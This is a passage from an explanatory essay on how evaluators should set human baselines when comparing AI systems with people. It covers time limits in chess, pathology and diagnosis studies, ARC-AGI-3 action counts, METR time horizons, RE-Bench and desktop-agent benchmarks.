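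To test how much Ace's fast reactions matter, an evaluator could hold back its measurements of the ball and the opponent until its total delay was about 200 milliseconds, and retrain it in simulation. If Ace still won, fast reactions would be a much less likely explanation for its wins, although its motors might still move the bat faster or more precisely than a person could. This test requires the builder's cooperation. An outside evaluator without it may find it easier to change the conditions for the human players.

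## Giving people more time or an easier interface

Instead of slowing a machine down, an evaluator can relieve people of the need to be fast. But easier conditions can change which choices are good, so the new test may measure a slightly different skill from the original task. There are five main options:

- *Longer limits.* A chess player with ten minutes instead of one loses a much smaller share of the time to dragging pieces. The player also gains time to think, so the result bears on an ample-time claim and not on an equal-time one.
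- *Pausing or taking turns.* If a Melee match stopped until both players had chosen their next move, reaction time would no longer matter. Anticipation and dividing attention would matter less too, although both are partly judgment.
- *Frozen situations.* The evaluator shows people a still position or a paused clip and asks what they would do. Everyone faces the same decisions and nobody has to hurry. But the pause itself reveals that something needs deciding, which a player in a real match has to notice unprompted.
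- *Software that carries out commands.* A StarCraft player could order "pull back the damaged units" and leave the clicking to a program. This removes slips of the hand, but it also makes delicate manoeuvres safer. Someone who has sensibly avoided them for years may need a lot of practice before using the help well.
- *Counting actions instead of seconds.* A person who leaves a maze in 40 moves gets the same score after one minute or twenty. This ignores slow hands, but it ignores slow thinking as well, and it makes planning cheap and experimenting expensive.

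Testing the same people under the original and the easier conditions shows how much the change helps them. Half should start with the original conditions and half with the easier ones, because people improve with practice.

### What extra time is worth in chess

Chess players compete at many speeds under nearly the same rules, so their games are unusually good evidence of how much time helps. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each side has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz allowed less than 5% of the normal time, yet the results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Players can't examine many sequences of moves at that speed, so the results suggest that much of the difference between strong and weak players comes from fast processes, such as recognizing familiar patterns.

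A high correlation means that strong players stay ahead of weak ones in blitz, but everyone could make twice as many mistakes without changing the order. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find blunders in hundreds of games by 23 grandmasters. The same grandmasters made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow tournament games.

Chabris and Hearst also examined rapid games that the grandmasters played blindfold, keeping the position in their heads. The grandmasters blundered no more often or seriously than in ordinary rapid games. More time apparently helped these players more than seeing the board did, though weaker players would surely play much worse without the board in view.

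A short time limit weakens the play of both people in a human contest. It weakens a modern chess program's play much less, because the program can find a strong move in a fraction of a second. A blitz baseline could therefore rank people against each other almost correctly and still understate how well they judge positions compared with a machine.

A newer study by Evan Russek and colleagues (2022) covers more than 12 million online games. Players thought for longer in positions where more planning was likely to improve their move, and this tendency was stronger among better players. Knowing when to think longer is part of playing well. An evaluator who allows exactly 30 seconds for every move prevents people from using that skill, so a total time budget that they can divide as they like is usually better.

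Game records are also a poor guide to how much extra time helps. Players think longest about the hardest positions, so a long think may often come before a bad move. To measure the effect of time, the evaluator has to give people different time limits on the same positions.

### Scoring each move against an engine

A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, can score each move separately. It estimates how good the position would be after its own preferred move and after the player's move. If the preferred move would leave the player 0.3 pawns ahead and the player's move leaves them 0.9 behind, the engine scores the move as a loss of 1.2 pawns. A good move gets credit whatever the result of the game, even if the player later runs out of time.

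Losing a pawn matters less when a player is already far ahead. The chess site Lichess converts an engine's evaluation into an expected result for the player. By its formula, losing one pawn in a level position lowers the expected result from 50% to about 41%, while going from eight pawns ahead to seven lowers it only from 95% to 93%. Averaging the change in expected result avoids treating a careless move in a won game as a serious mistake.

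The positions also have to be comparable. In 2016, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied errors in millions of recorded chess games. They used positions with so few pieces left that computers had solved them, so they could identify errors exactly instead of relying on an engine's estimates. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time available. A cautious player who steers into simple positions can therefore lose little per move without judging hard ones well. Giving people and the machine the same positions removes this advantage.

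Even on the same positions, the engine's choice may not be best for a person. Suppose an attack wins only if the attacker finds ten exact moves in a row, and a player has a 90% chance of finding each one. They will complete the attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A quieter move that keeps a small advantage may be the better decision for them, just as aiming further from the penalty zone was better for someone with an unsteady hand. Engine scoring measures how far a move falls short of ideal play, so it doesn't quite measure how well the player chose given their own ability.

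An engine also shouldn't grade its own moves or those of a closely related engine, since it would tend to rate them as good. A different, stronger engine is a better grader. Most tasks outside board games have no grader that is clearly better than both contestants, so evaluators need another source of correct answers.

### Pathologists with two hours and with thirty

In pathology, a laboratory test can often provide the correct answer. Breast cancer often spreads to the lymph nodes first, so pathologists look for small deposits of tumour in slices of lymph node tissue. A special stain makes tumour cells much easier to see. Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases*, used this stain to check every slide that was difficult or appeared free of tumour.

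The CAMELYON16 competition gave research teams 270 scanned slides for training. The 23 teams that finished submitted 32 algorithms, which rated how likely each of 129 new slides was to contain tumour. The new slides included 49 with tumour. The organisers also asked 11 pathologists to rate the 129 slides within two hours, in a session meant to resemble routine work. Another pathologist examined them with no time limit.

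| | AUC | Tumour slides found | Tumour-free slides identified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.994 | – | – | – |
| 11 pathologists, two-hour limit (averages) | 0.810 | 62.8% | 98.5% | 2 hours (median) |
| One pathologist, no limit | 0.966 | 93.8% | 98.7% | About 30 hours |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random slide with tumour gets a higher rating than a random slide without it, with ties counting as half. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser 0.5.

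The two-hour limit came from trials with four other pathologists, and the organisers let people exceed it. Panel members took between 72 and 180 minutes, with a median of about 56 seconds per slide, compared with about 14 minutes per slide for the pathologist without a limit. The panel found 92.9% of slides with a deposit wider than 2 millimetres, but only 38.3% of those whose largest deposit measured 0.2 to 2 millimetres.

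The best algorithm beat the panel by 0.184, so "AI beats pathologists" is accurate for that comparison. Its lead over the unhurried pathologist was 0.028, and its score falls within the 95% confidence interval for the pathologist's score (0.927 to 0.998), so "AI matches an expert with enough time" is a better summary of that result. On a separate task, marking each individual deposit, the unhurried pathologist found 72.4% with no false alarms. The best algorithm found about the same share with one false alarm per 80 tumour-free slides.

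The two human baselines differ in more than time. The panel looked at glass slides through a microscope, while the unhurried pathologist viewed scans on a screen and had to mark every deposit, which encourages a thorough search. One person also can't represent all pathologists. Having the same people read comparable slides with and without time pressure would give a better estimate of how much the extra time helped.

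The scoring may also have favoured the algorithms. The pathologists chose among five levels of confidence, from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". If they had only answered yes or no, their AUC would have been the average of 62.8% and 98.5%, or about 0.807, which is very close to their actual score of 0.810. Their finer ratings evidently added very little, while the algorithms could rank every slide on a continuous scale. The comparison also sets the best of 32 algorithms, at 0.994, against the average of 11 pathologists, the best of whom scored 0.884.

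Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues argue that unlimited time isn't a fair measure of routine accuracy. That is a good reason to use the panel for a claim about outcomes, because patients get the minute-long reading, not the 14-minute one. The panel is still an imperfect baseline for that claim, since pathologists in ordinary practice can order the special stain when they are unsure. It is the wrong baseline for a claim about judgment with ample time.

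Later summaries don't always give both comparisons. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* compares the algorithms only with the panel, although it mentions the time constraint. *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases* adds that the algorithms did not surpass pathologists who had no time limit.

### Doctors without their usual help

A test can also deprive professionals of tools and colleagues. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through difficult published cases by asking questions and ordering tests before it names a disease. In the first version of the study, from 2025, 21 American and British doctors worked through such cases without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. They diagnosed 20% correctly, while the system's best configuration reached 85.5%. Critics objected that doctors don't normally work without these resources,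 especially on unusual cases. Microsoft acknowledged the restriction but defended it as a fair way to measure raw human performance.

The later, peer-reviewed version attracted much wider attention. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the system's accuracy as 83%, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that this was a controlled simulation, but its full headline compares the system with "real doctors", a broader group than generalists in a simulation.

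Results like these are good evidence that the system diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone, but weaker evidence about medical practice, where a generalist might look up a rare disease or send the patient to a specialist. Letting doctors search freely would cause a different problem, since they might find the published case and its diagnosis. Using unpublished cases and giving doctors reference books and a colleague to consult would avoid both problems.

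The same disagreement affects broader claims. In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working independently would probably provide better cognitive care than doctors, whether or not the doctors used AI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they cited were only simulations and that some contradicted their conclusion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Whyte's first point is a strong objection to a claim about outcomes but a weaker one to a claim about diagnostic judgment, which a simulation can test well if the doctors have what they need to decide.

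### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* avoid time pressure because they are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. Only commands that affect the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

For each level, the score compares the human baseline, h, with the number of actions the machine took, a:

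level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio of baseline actions to machine actions were not squared, a machine that took twice as many actions as a person would earn 50%, which the designers thought too generous. Squaring also makes scores easy to misread, because a machine that scores 50% on a level has used only about 41% more actions than the baseline. In official tests, the organisers stop a machine at five times the human figure to save money, so the machine that needs 100 actions would stop at 50 and score nothing.

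The baseline comes from members of the public who had never seen the games. They came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. First attempts matter because the test measures how efficiently someone learns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported that persistent players could eventually reach the smallest possible number of actions, which would reflect memory of the solution.

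When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize replaced it the following month and explained why in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing, so a very tight baseline rewarded luck. ARC Prize now ranks everyone who completed a level by number of actions and uses the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish.

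They also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Previously, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100% overall, even by easily beating it on every other level. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the machines' later progress.

The new baseline still describes people who succeeded. A game qualifies if at least two people finish it, and those who fail a level don't affect its baseline. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The pseudonymous critic momom2 calls the approach "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their statistics to get the result they wanted. The criticism of the selection is sound, though the term is harsh because ARC Prize publishes the method and the attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our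 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player throughout, rather than a typical person.

The time limit probably caused few of the failures. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed seem to have given up long before the limit.

### Standard and adapted test setups

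A model's score on *ARC-AGI-3* depends heavily on what it can remember between moves. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI found that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out much of the game again on each turn.

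When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software built for the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software of this kind, which has models write each game's rules as a program and plan inside it.

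ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard setup and an adapted one that preserves a model's reasoning. The scores below are for 55 games that the organisers keep private. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the latest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | When | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
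| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison, 7.8% for Sol against 99.9% for Astra, mixes the two setups. Under the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

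The standard setup is useful for comparing models with one another, because they all work under the same rules. The adapted setup is closer to how people work, since they can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Memory seems to matter more here than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard setup at maximum effort.

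### What an action count hides

At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it learns the games from less experience than people need. But the action count leaves out everything the model does between actions. It can evaluate thousands of possible moves internally and submit only the best one, and its score will be the same as if it had found that move immediately.

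This matters a great deal for a claim about efficiency, but less for one about ample-time judgment. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so fewer actions didn't mean a cheaper solution. ARC Prize notes that most of the human fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part, and that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

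External tools widen the difference. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and models of how the guards in one game moved. It could then test plans on its own copy of the game, where mistakes didn't use up any actions. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together.

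The people and the machine also had different incentives. The people earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session and nothing extra for using fewer actions. Pressing a key to see what happened carried no penalty for them, while a long pause to think used up time they could have spent earning the next $5. The organisers scored the machine the opposite way, penalising actions but not time spent thinking. The human baseline may therefore contain many quick experiments that careful players would have avoided.

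An evaluator could test a second group of first-time players with no time limit, a scratch pad and a bonus for every action they save. If this group needed far fewer actions than the baseline players, part of Astra's 51.7% lead would reflect the baseline players' haste. The evaluator could also report time and computing cost next to the action count, to show how much thinking went into each side's play.

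## Setting baselines for computer work

An evaluator can count moves in a puzzle game, but fixing a program or filling in a spreadsheet has no such natural unit. Benchmarks of computer work therefore often measure a task by how long it takes people. The best-known example is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, and the model's own working time doesn't count. If people type slowly, the tasks look longer and the model's time horizon rises, even though the model has done nothing differently.

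### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest ones take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Time people.* Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR keeps the times of those who succeed.
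2. *Average the times.* METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. For one run of 1 hour and one of 4 hours it is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.
3. *Test the model.* The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. *Fit a curve* that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

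The curve is

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts β at about 0.6 on average. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of tasks that are about 24 minutes long, 65% of one-hour tasks, and 35% of four-hour tasks. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

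A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

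The longest horizon has grown from seconds to days. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR warned in March that recent estimates are much noisier than those of 2025 because the task set contains few very long tasks.

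| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – | Faisal |

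These figures come from different versions of the task set, so they aren't strictly comparable. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks estimated to take people far longer. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The original trend for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

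### What the human times contain

In an invented example, METR hires someone to fix a bug in an unfamiliar program, and the attempt takes three hours. The person might spend 10 minutes reading the instructions, 50 learning the code, 20 typing and 25 waiting for tests to run. They would spend the remaining 75 minutes, or 42% of the total, mainly working out the cause and deciding what to do.

METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection.

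Learning unfamiliar code can take longer than the rest of a task combined. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. The AI agents' success rates were in line with those expected from the contractors' times and worse than those expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire.

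Familiarity with a codebase is distinct from both manual speed and general good judgment. A company deciding whether a model could replace its regular staff needs to know how long the code's maintainers take. An evaluator comparing how well people and models make programming decisions could let both explore the code before timing starts.

Time spent waiting for programs needs separate treatment because it affects both people and models. A test suite that takes ten minutes to run delays a model as much as a person, though the model may wait less overall if it can run the suite less often. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and look up fewer things. Part of their speed therefore comes from knowing more, and removing typing time from the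 human figures wouldn't correct for that.

### How execution affects the trend

Typing and pointing matter most in the shortest tasks. At the standard keystroke-level times, pointing at the right file and clicking on it takes 1.3 seconds, or 43% of a three-second task. Someone who presses 10,000 keys during an eight-hour task spends about 33 minutes typing, or 7% of the time, and probably plans the next lines during some of those minutes.

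If execution time made up the same share of every task, removing it would leave the trend unchanged. If that share were 25%, for example, a two-hour horizon would become 1.5 hours and a 12-hour horizon would become nine hours, so the second would still be six times the first.

If execution's share of the time changes with task length, removing execution alters the trend, but only slightly over a long range. Growth from two seconds to eight hours takes 13.8 doublings. If execution is 43% of the time at the short end and 7% at the long end, removing it reduces these horizons to about 1.1 seconds and 7.4 hours, which are 14.5 doublings apart. A doubling time of seven months would fall to 6.7 months.

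The effect can be larger over a short range. Suppose every task includes five minutes of reading instructions. Growth from ten minutes to two hours is then growth from 5 minutes of work to 115, which is 4.5 doublings instead of 3.6. A measured doubling time of seven months would become about five and a half, so including the reading time understates the models' progress. For horizons of a day or more, five minutes of reading makes almost no difference.

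Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for other reasons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty rose at a close to steady rate for most task lengths but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

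A fixed overhead can't explain the flat stretch. It would make easy and hard tasks look more alike in length, so difficulty would rise more steeply with measured time. An overhead that varies between tasks could help explain it. If one ten-minute task is mostly reading and another is mostly programming, we can't tell much from their equal length about how hard either is for a model.

### METR's own cautions

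In January 2026 METR published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought that many readers overstated the precision of the results. Several concern the human times:

- *Skill.* METR hired skilled professionals, but top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Using their times would shorten the horizons.
- *Context.* The tasks are self-contained and need little knowledge of a particular codebase, unlike most professional work.
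- *Failed attempts.* METR leaves these out of the times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If someone gives up after six hours, the task might reasonably count as taking more than six, which would lengthen the horizons.
- *Averaging.* The ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

Different conventions could therefore shift a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. The shifts don't all go the same way, so they may partly cancel out.

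Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at tasks of a minute or longer, of which only 286 succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A claim about the rate of progress is therefore much safer than a claim that a particular model can do twelve hours of human work.

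Many of the human times for long tasks are estimates. The January 2026 version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. If METR's staff consistently misjudge how long such work takes, the recent trend could be too steep or too shallow.

Witkin makes a harsher criticism, that METR's pay scheme gave people an incentive to work slowly. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, with a bonus for success and another for being the fastest. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took. For someone on $60 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, it came to $240. Working an extra hour earned $60, so they could expect to earn more by slowing down unless it reduced their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. This doesn't show that anyone did slow down, but METR could remove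 the incentive by paying a fixed fee for each completed task.

Witkin also disputes that the trend holds despite errors in the human times. Specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. If they finished the eight-hour tasks in half the time and the one-minute tasks no faster, a seven-month doubling time would become 7.9 months. That change is real but small, whereas Witkin concludes that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

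### Human-level as a comparison of success rates

A 50% success rate is a convenient standard, but it isn't based on human performance. Fitting the same kind of curve to METR's data on people gives them a success rate of 50% on tasks that take 98 minutes and only about 22% on tasks that take 16 hours. By the 50% standard, GPT-5 was already ahead of them, with a horizon of 137 minutes.

Some analysts therefore define human-level by comparing the two curves. A model is at human level up to the task length at which its success rate falls below people's. If m stands for the model and p for people, the curves cross where

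log₂ t = (βₘ × log₂ hₘ − βₚ × log₂ hₚ) / (βₘ − βₚ)

GPT-5's success rate fell faster than the hired professionals' as tasks got longer, with a β of 0.58 against 0.39. The formula gives log₂ t ≈ 8.1, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the professionals on tasks up to that length and less reliable on longer ones.

The definition becomes unstable when the curves are nearly parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 had a β of 0.40, very close to people's, and the crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The exact figure is unreliable because a tiny change in either slope would change it enormously. The result is still evidence that the model was at least as reliable as METR's human participants on every length of task in the set.

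METR has resisted using people's failures this way, because many of those failures had causes that don't apply to models. Someone paid by the hour may abandon a frustrating task that they could have finished with more time or a larger reward. If better-paid people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would have been ahead only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. The same assumption delayed the date when models were projected to overtake people on tasks of every length, but by months rather than years.

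The dispute is therefore mainly about the human participants. Until evaluators test people who have good reasons to persist, a crossing point only compares a model with particular contractors on a particular pay scheme. It would help to record why each attempt ended. An attempt counts as a failure whether the person ran out of time, lost interest or chose a hopeless approach, but only the choice of a hopeless approach clearly reflects judgment.

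### Work without an automatic score

A program could score all of METR's original tasks, which tends to exclude work that depends on judging what is worth doing. The November 2026 update added some tasks that require this judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

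These results reflect decision quality more directly than a time horizon does, because experts reviewed the models' choices rather than inferring judgment from the hours a person would need. However, the standard was the staff's own opinion, and a blind comparison with designs by people would be stronger evidence.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch needed done, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from another index of model ability, so some of the gap could come from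 the conversion. Much of the rest may reflect context, since employees give models jobs that depend on background information only the employees have.

### The same tasks with more time

A single time limit can hide whether an AI agent is better than people or only faster. To separate the two, RE-Bench, published in 2024 by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, compared people and AI agents at several time budgets. Its seven tasks come from machine-learning research, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them.

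With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast, but gained less from extra time. An evaluator who tested only one time limit could have reported a large lead for either the agents or the experts, depending on the limit.

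The 32 hours were spread over several attempts and only the best result counted, so part of the experts' gain at that budget came from having more tries. The agents could also submit the best of several attempts, but repeated attempts help less if they all get stuck in the same place.

Those scores are now out of date. METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If β is still 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies success on about 59% of eight-hour tasks, and a 40-hour horizon implies 80%. These are predictions for eight-hour tasks in general, not RE-Bench results, but they suggest that people have lost most of the lead they once had when given eight hours.

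Researchers can also use time budgets to compare people who work with different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a machine-learning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups were people, typing and reading speed should affect the result much less than when comparing a person with a machine.

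### Clicks and delays on a desktop

In work that uses a screen and mouse, AI agents can be worse than people at operating the controls. METR's 2025 comparison of different kinds of work found that time horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. One of the benchmarks was OSWorld, which has agents do everyday jobs in ordinary desktop programs. The original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

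A model that chooses the right button but clicks beside it has made an execution error, so those early scores understated how well models decided what to do. But misplaced clicks can't fully explain the short horizons, because horizons were also short on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which agents can read a page's underlying structure as text.

OSWorld measures whether an agent finishes a task, not how long it takes. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang added a sequence of steps worked out by people for each task and examined the agents' efficiency. Tasks that take a person a few minutes could take an agent tens of minutes. Most of the delay came from calls to the language model to plan and to check the agent's progress. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Of the 16 agents tested, even those with the highest OSWorld scores took at least 1.4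 times as many steps as necessary.

An evaluator can use such records to divide an agent's slowness into two factors:

total time = number of steps × average time per step

Suppose a person finishes a job in 10 steps of 4 seconds each, and an agent takes 20 steps of 16 seconds each. The agent takes eight times as long because it uses twice as many steps and spends four times as long on each. A faster computer could eliminate the difference in time per step without improving the agent's decisions.

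The factor of two is closer to a measure of judgment, but it can also include execution. An agent's extra step may come from an execution error, such as clicking beside a button and having to try again, or from a poor choice, such as opening the wrong menu. The evaluator would have to read through the steps to tell them apart. The same applies to people, whose unnecessary steps may include harmless habits such as saving a file twice.

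### Games that wait for the model

Slow thinking does an agent no harm on a desktop that doesn't change, but it can make the agent lose a live game, as happened to some of the language models that played StarCraft. An evaluator can pause the game whenever such a model is thinking to learn whether it loses because its decisions are poor or because they come too late.

*VideoGameBench* (2025), by Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, did this with popular games from the 1990s. In the ordinary version, the game keeps running while the model chooses its next action. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the game until the model responds. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% with pauses.

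The pause more than tripled the model's score, so delay was clearly a handicap. But the model still left more than 98% of the material unfinished when it had all the time it wanted, so delay can't have been its main problem. It must also have struggled to read the screen, remember what it had done or choose sensible actions. The difference between the two scores, 1.1 percentage points, shows how little the extra time helped, whereas their ratio alone would make speed look decisive.

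Pausing also removes most of the model's need to anticipate. A person playing without pauses still has to anticipate, so a fair comparison of judgment with ample time would let the person pause too.

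## Combining the measurements and wording the claim

Pausing a game gives a machine more time to decide, but the machine still carries out its own choices. To see how decisions and execution combine, an evaluator can treat them as separate jobs and give each one to a person or a machine. This two-by-two design produces four scores. In an invented example, measured in points, they are:

| | Human execution | Machine execution |
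|---|---|---|
| Person decides | 50 | 62 |
| Machine decides | 58 | 85 |

A claim about outcomes requires only the person's score of 50 and the machine's score of 85, a difference of 35 points. For a claim about decisions, the evaluator compares scores within a column, where execution stays the same. Replacing the person's decisions with the machine's adds 8 points with human execution (58 − 50) and 23 with machine execution (85 − 62). Within a row, where decisions stay the same, switching from human to machine execution adds 12 points with the person's decisions (62 − 50) and 27 with the machine's (85 − 58).

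### The interaction

If the two improvements simply added up, a machine that did both jobs would score 50 + 8 + 12 = 70. The other 15 points are the *interaction*, the part of the gap that appears only when better decisions and better execution come together:

interaction = 85 − 62 − 58 + 50 = 15

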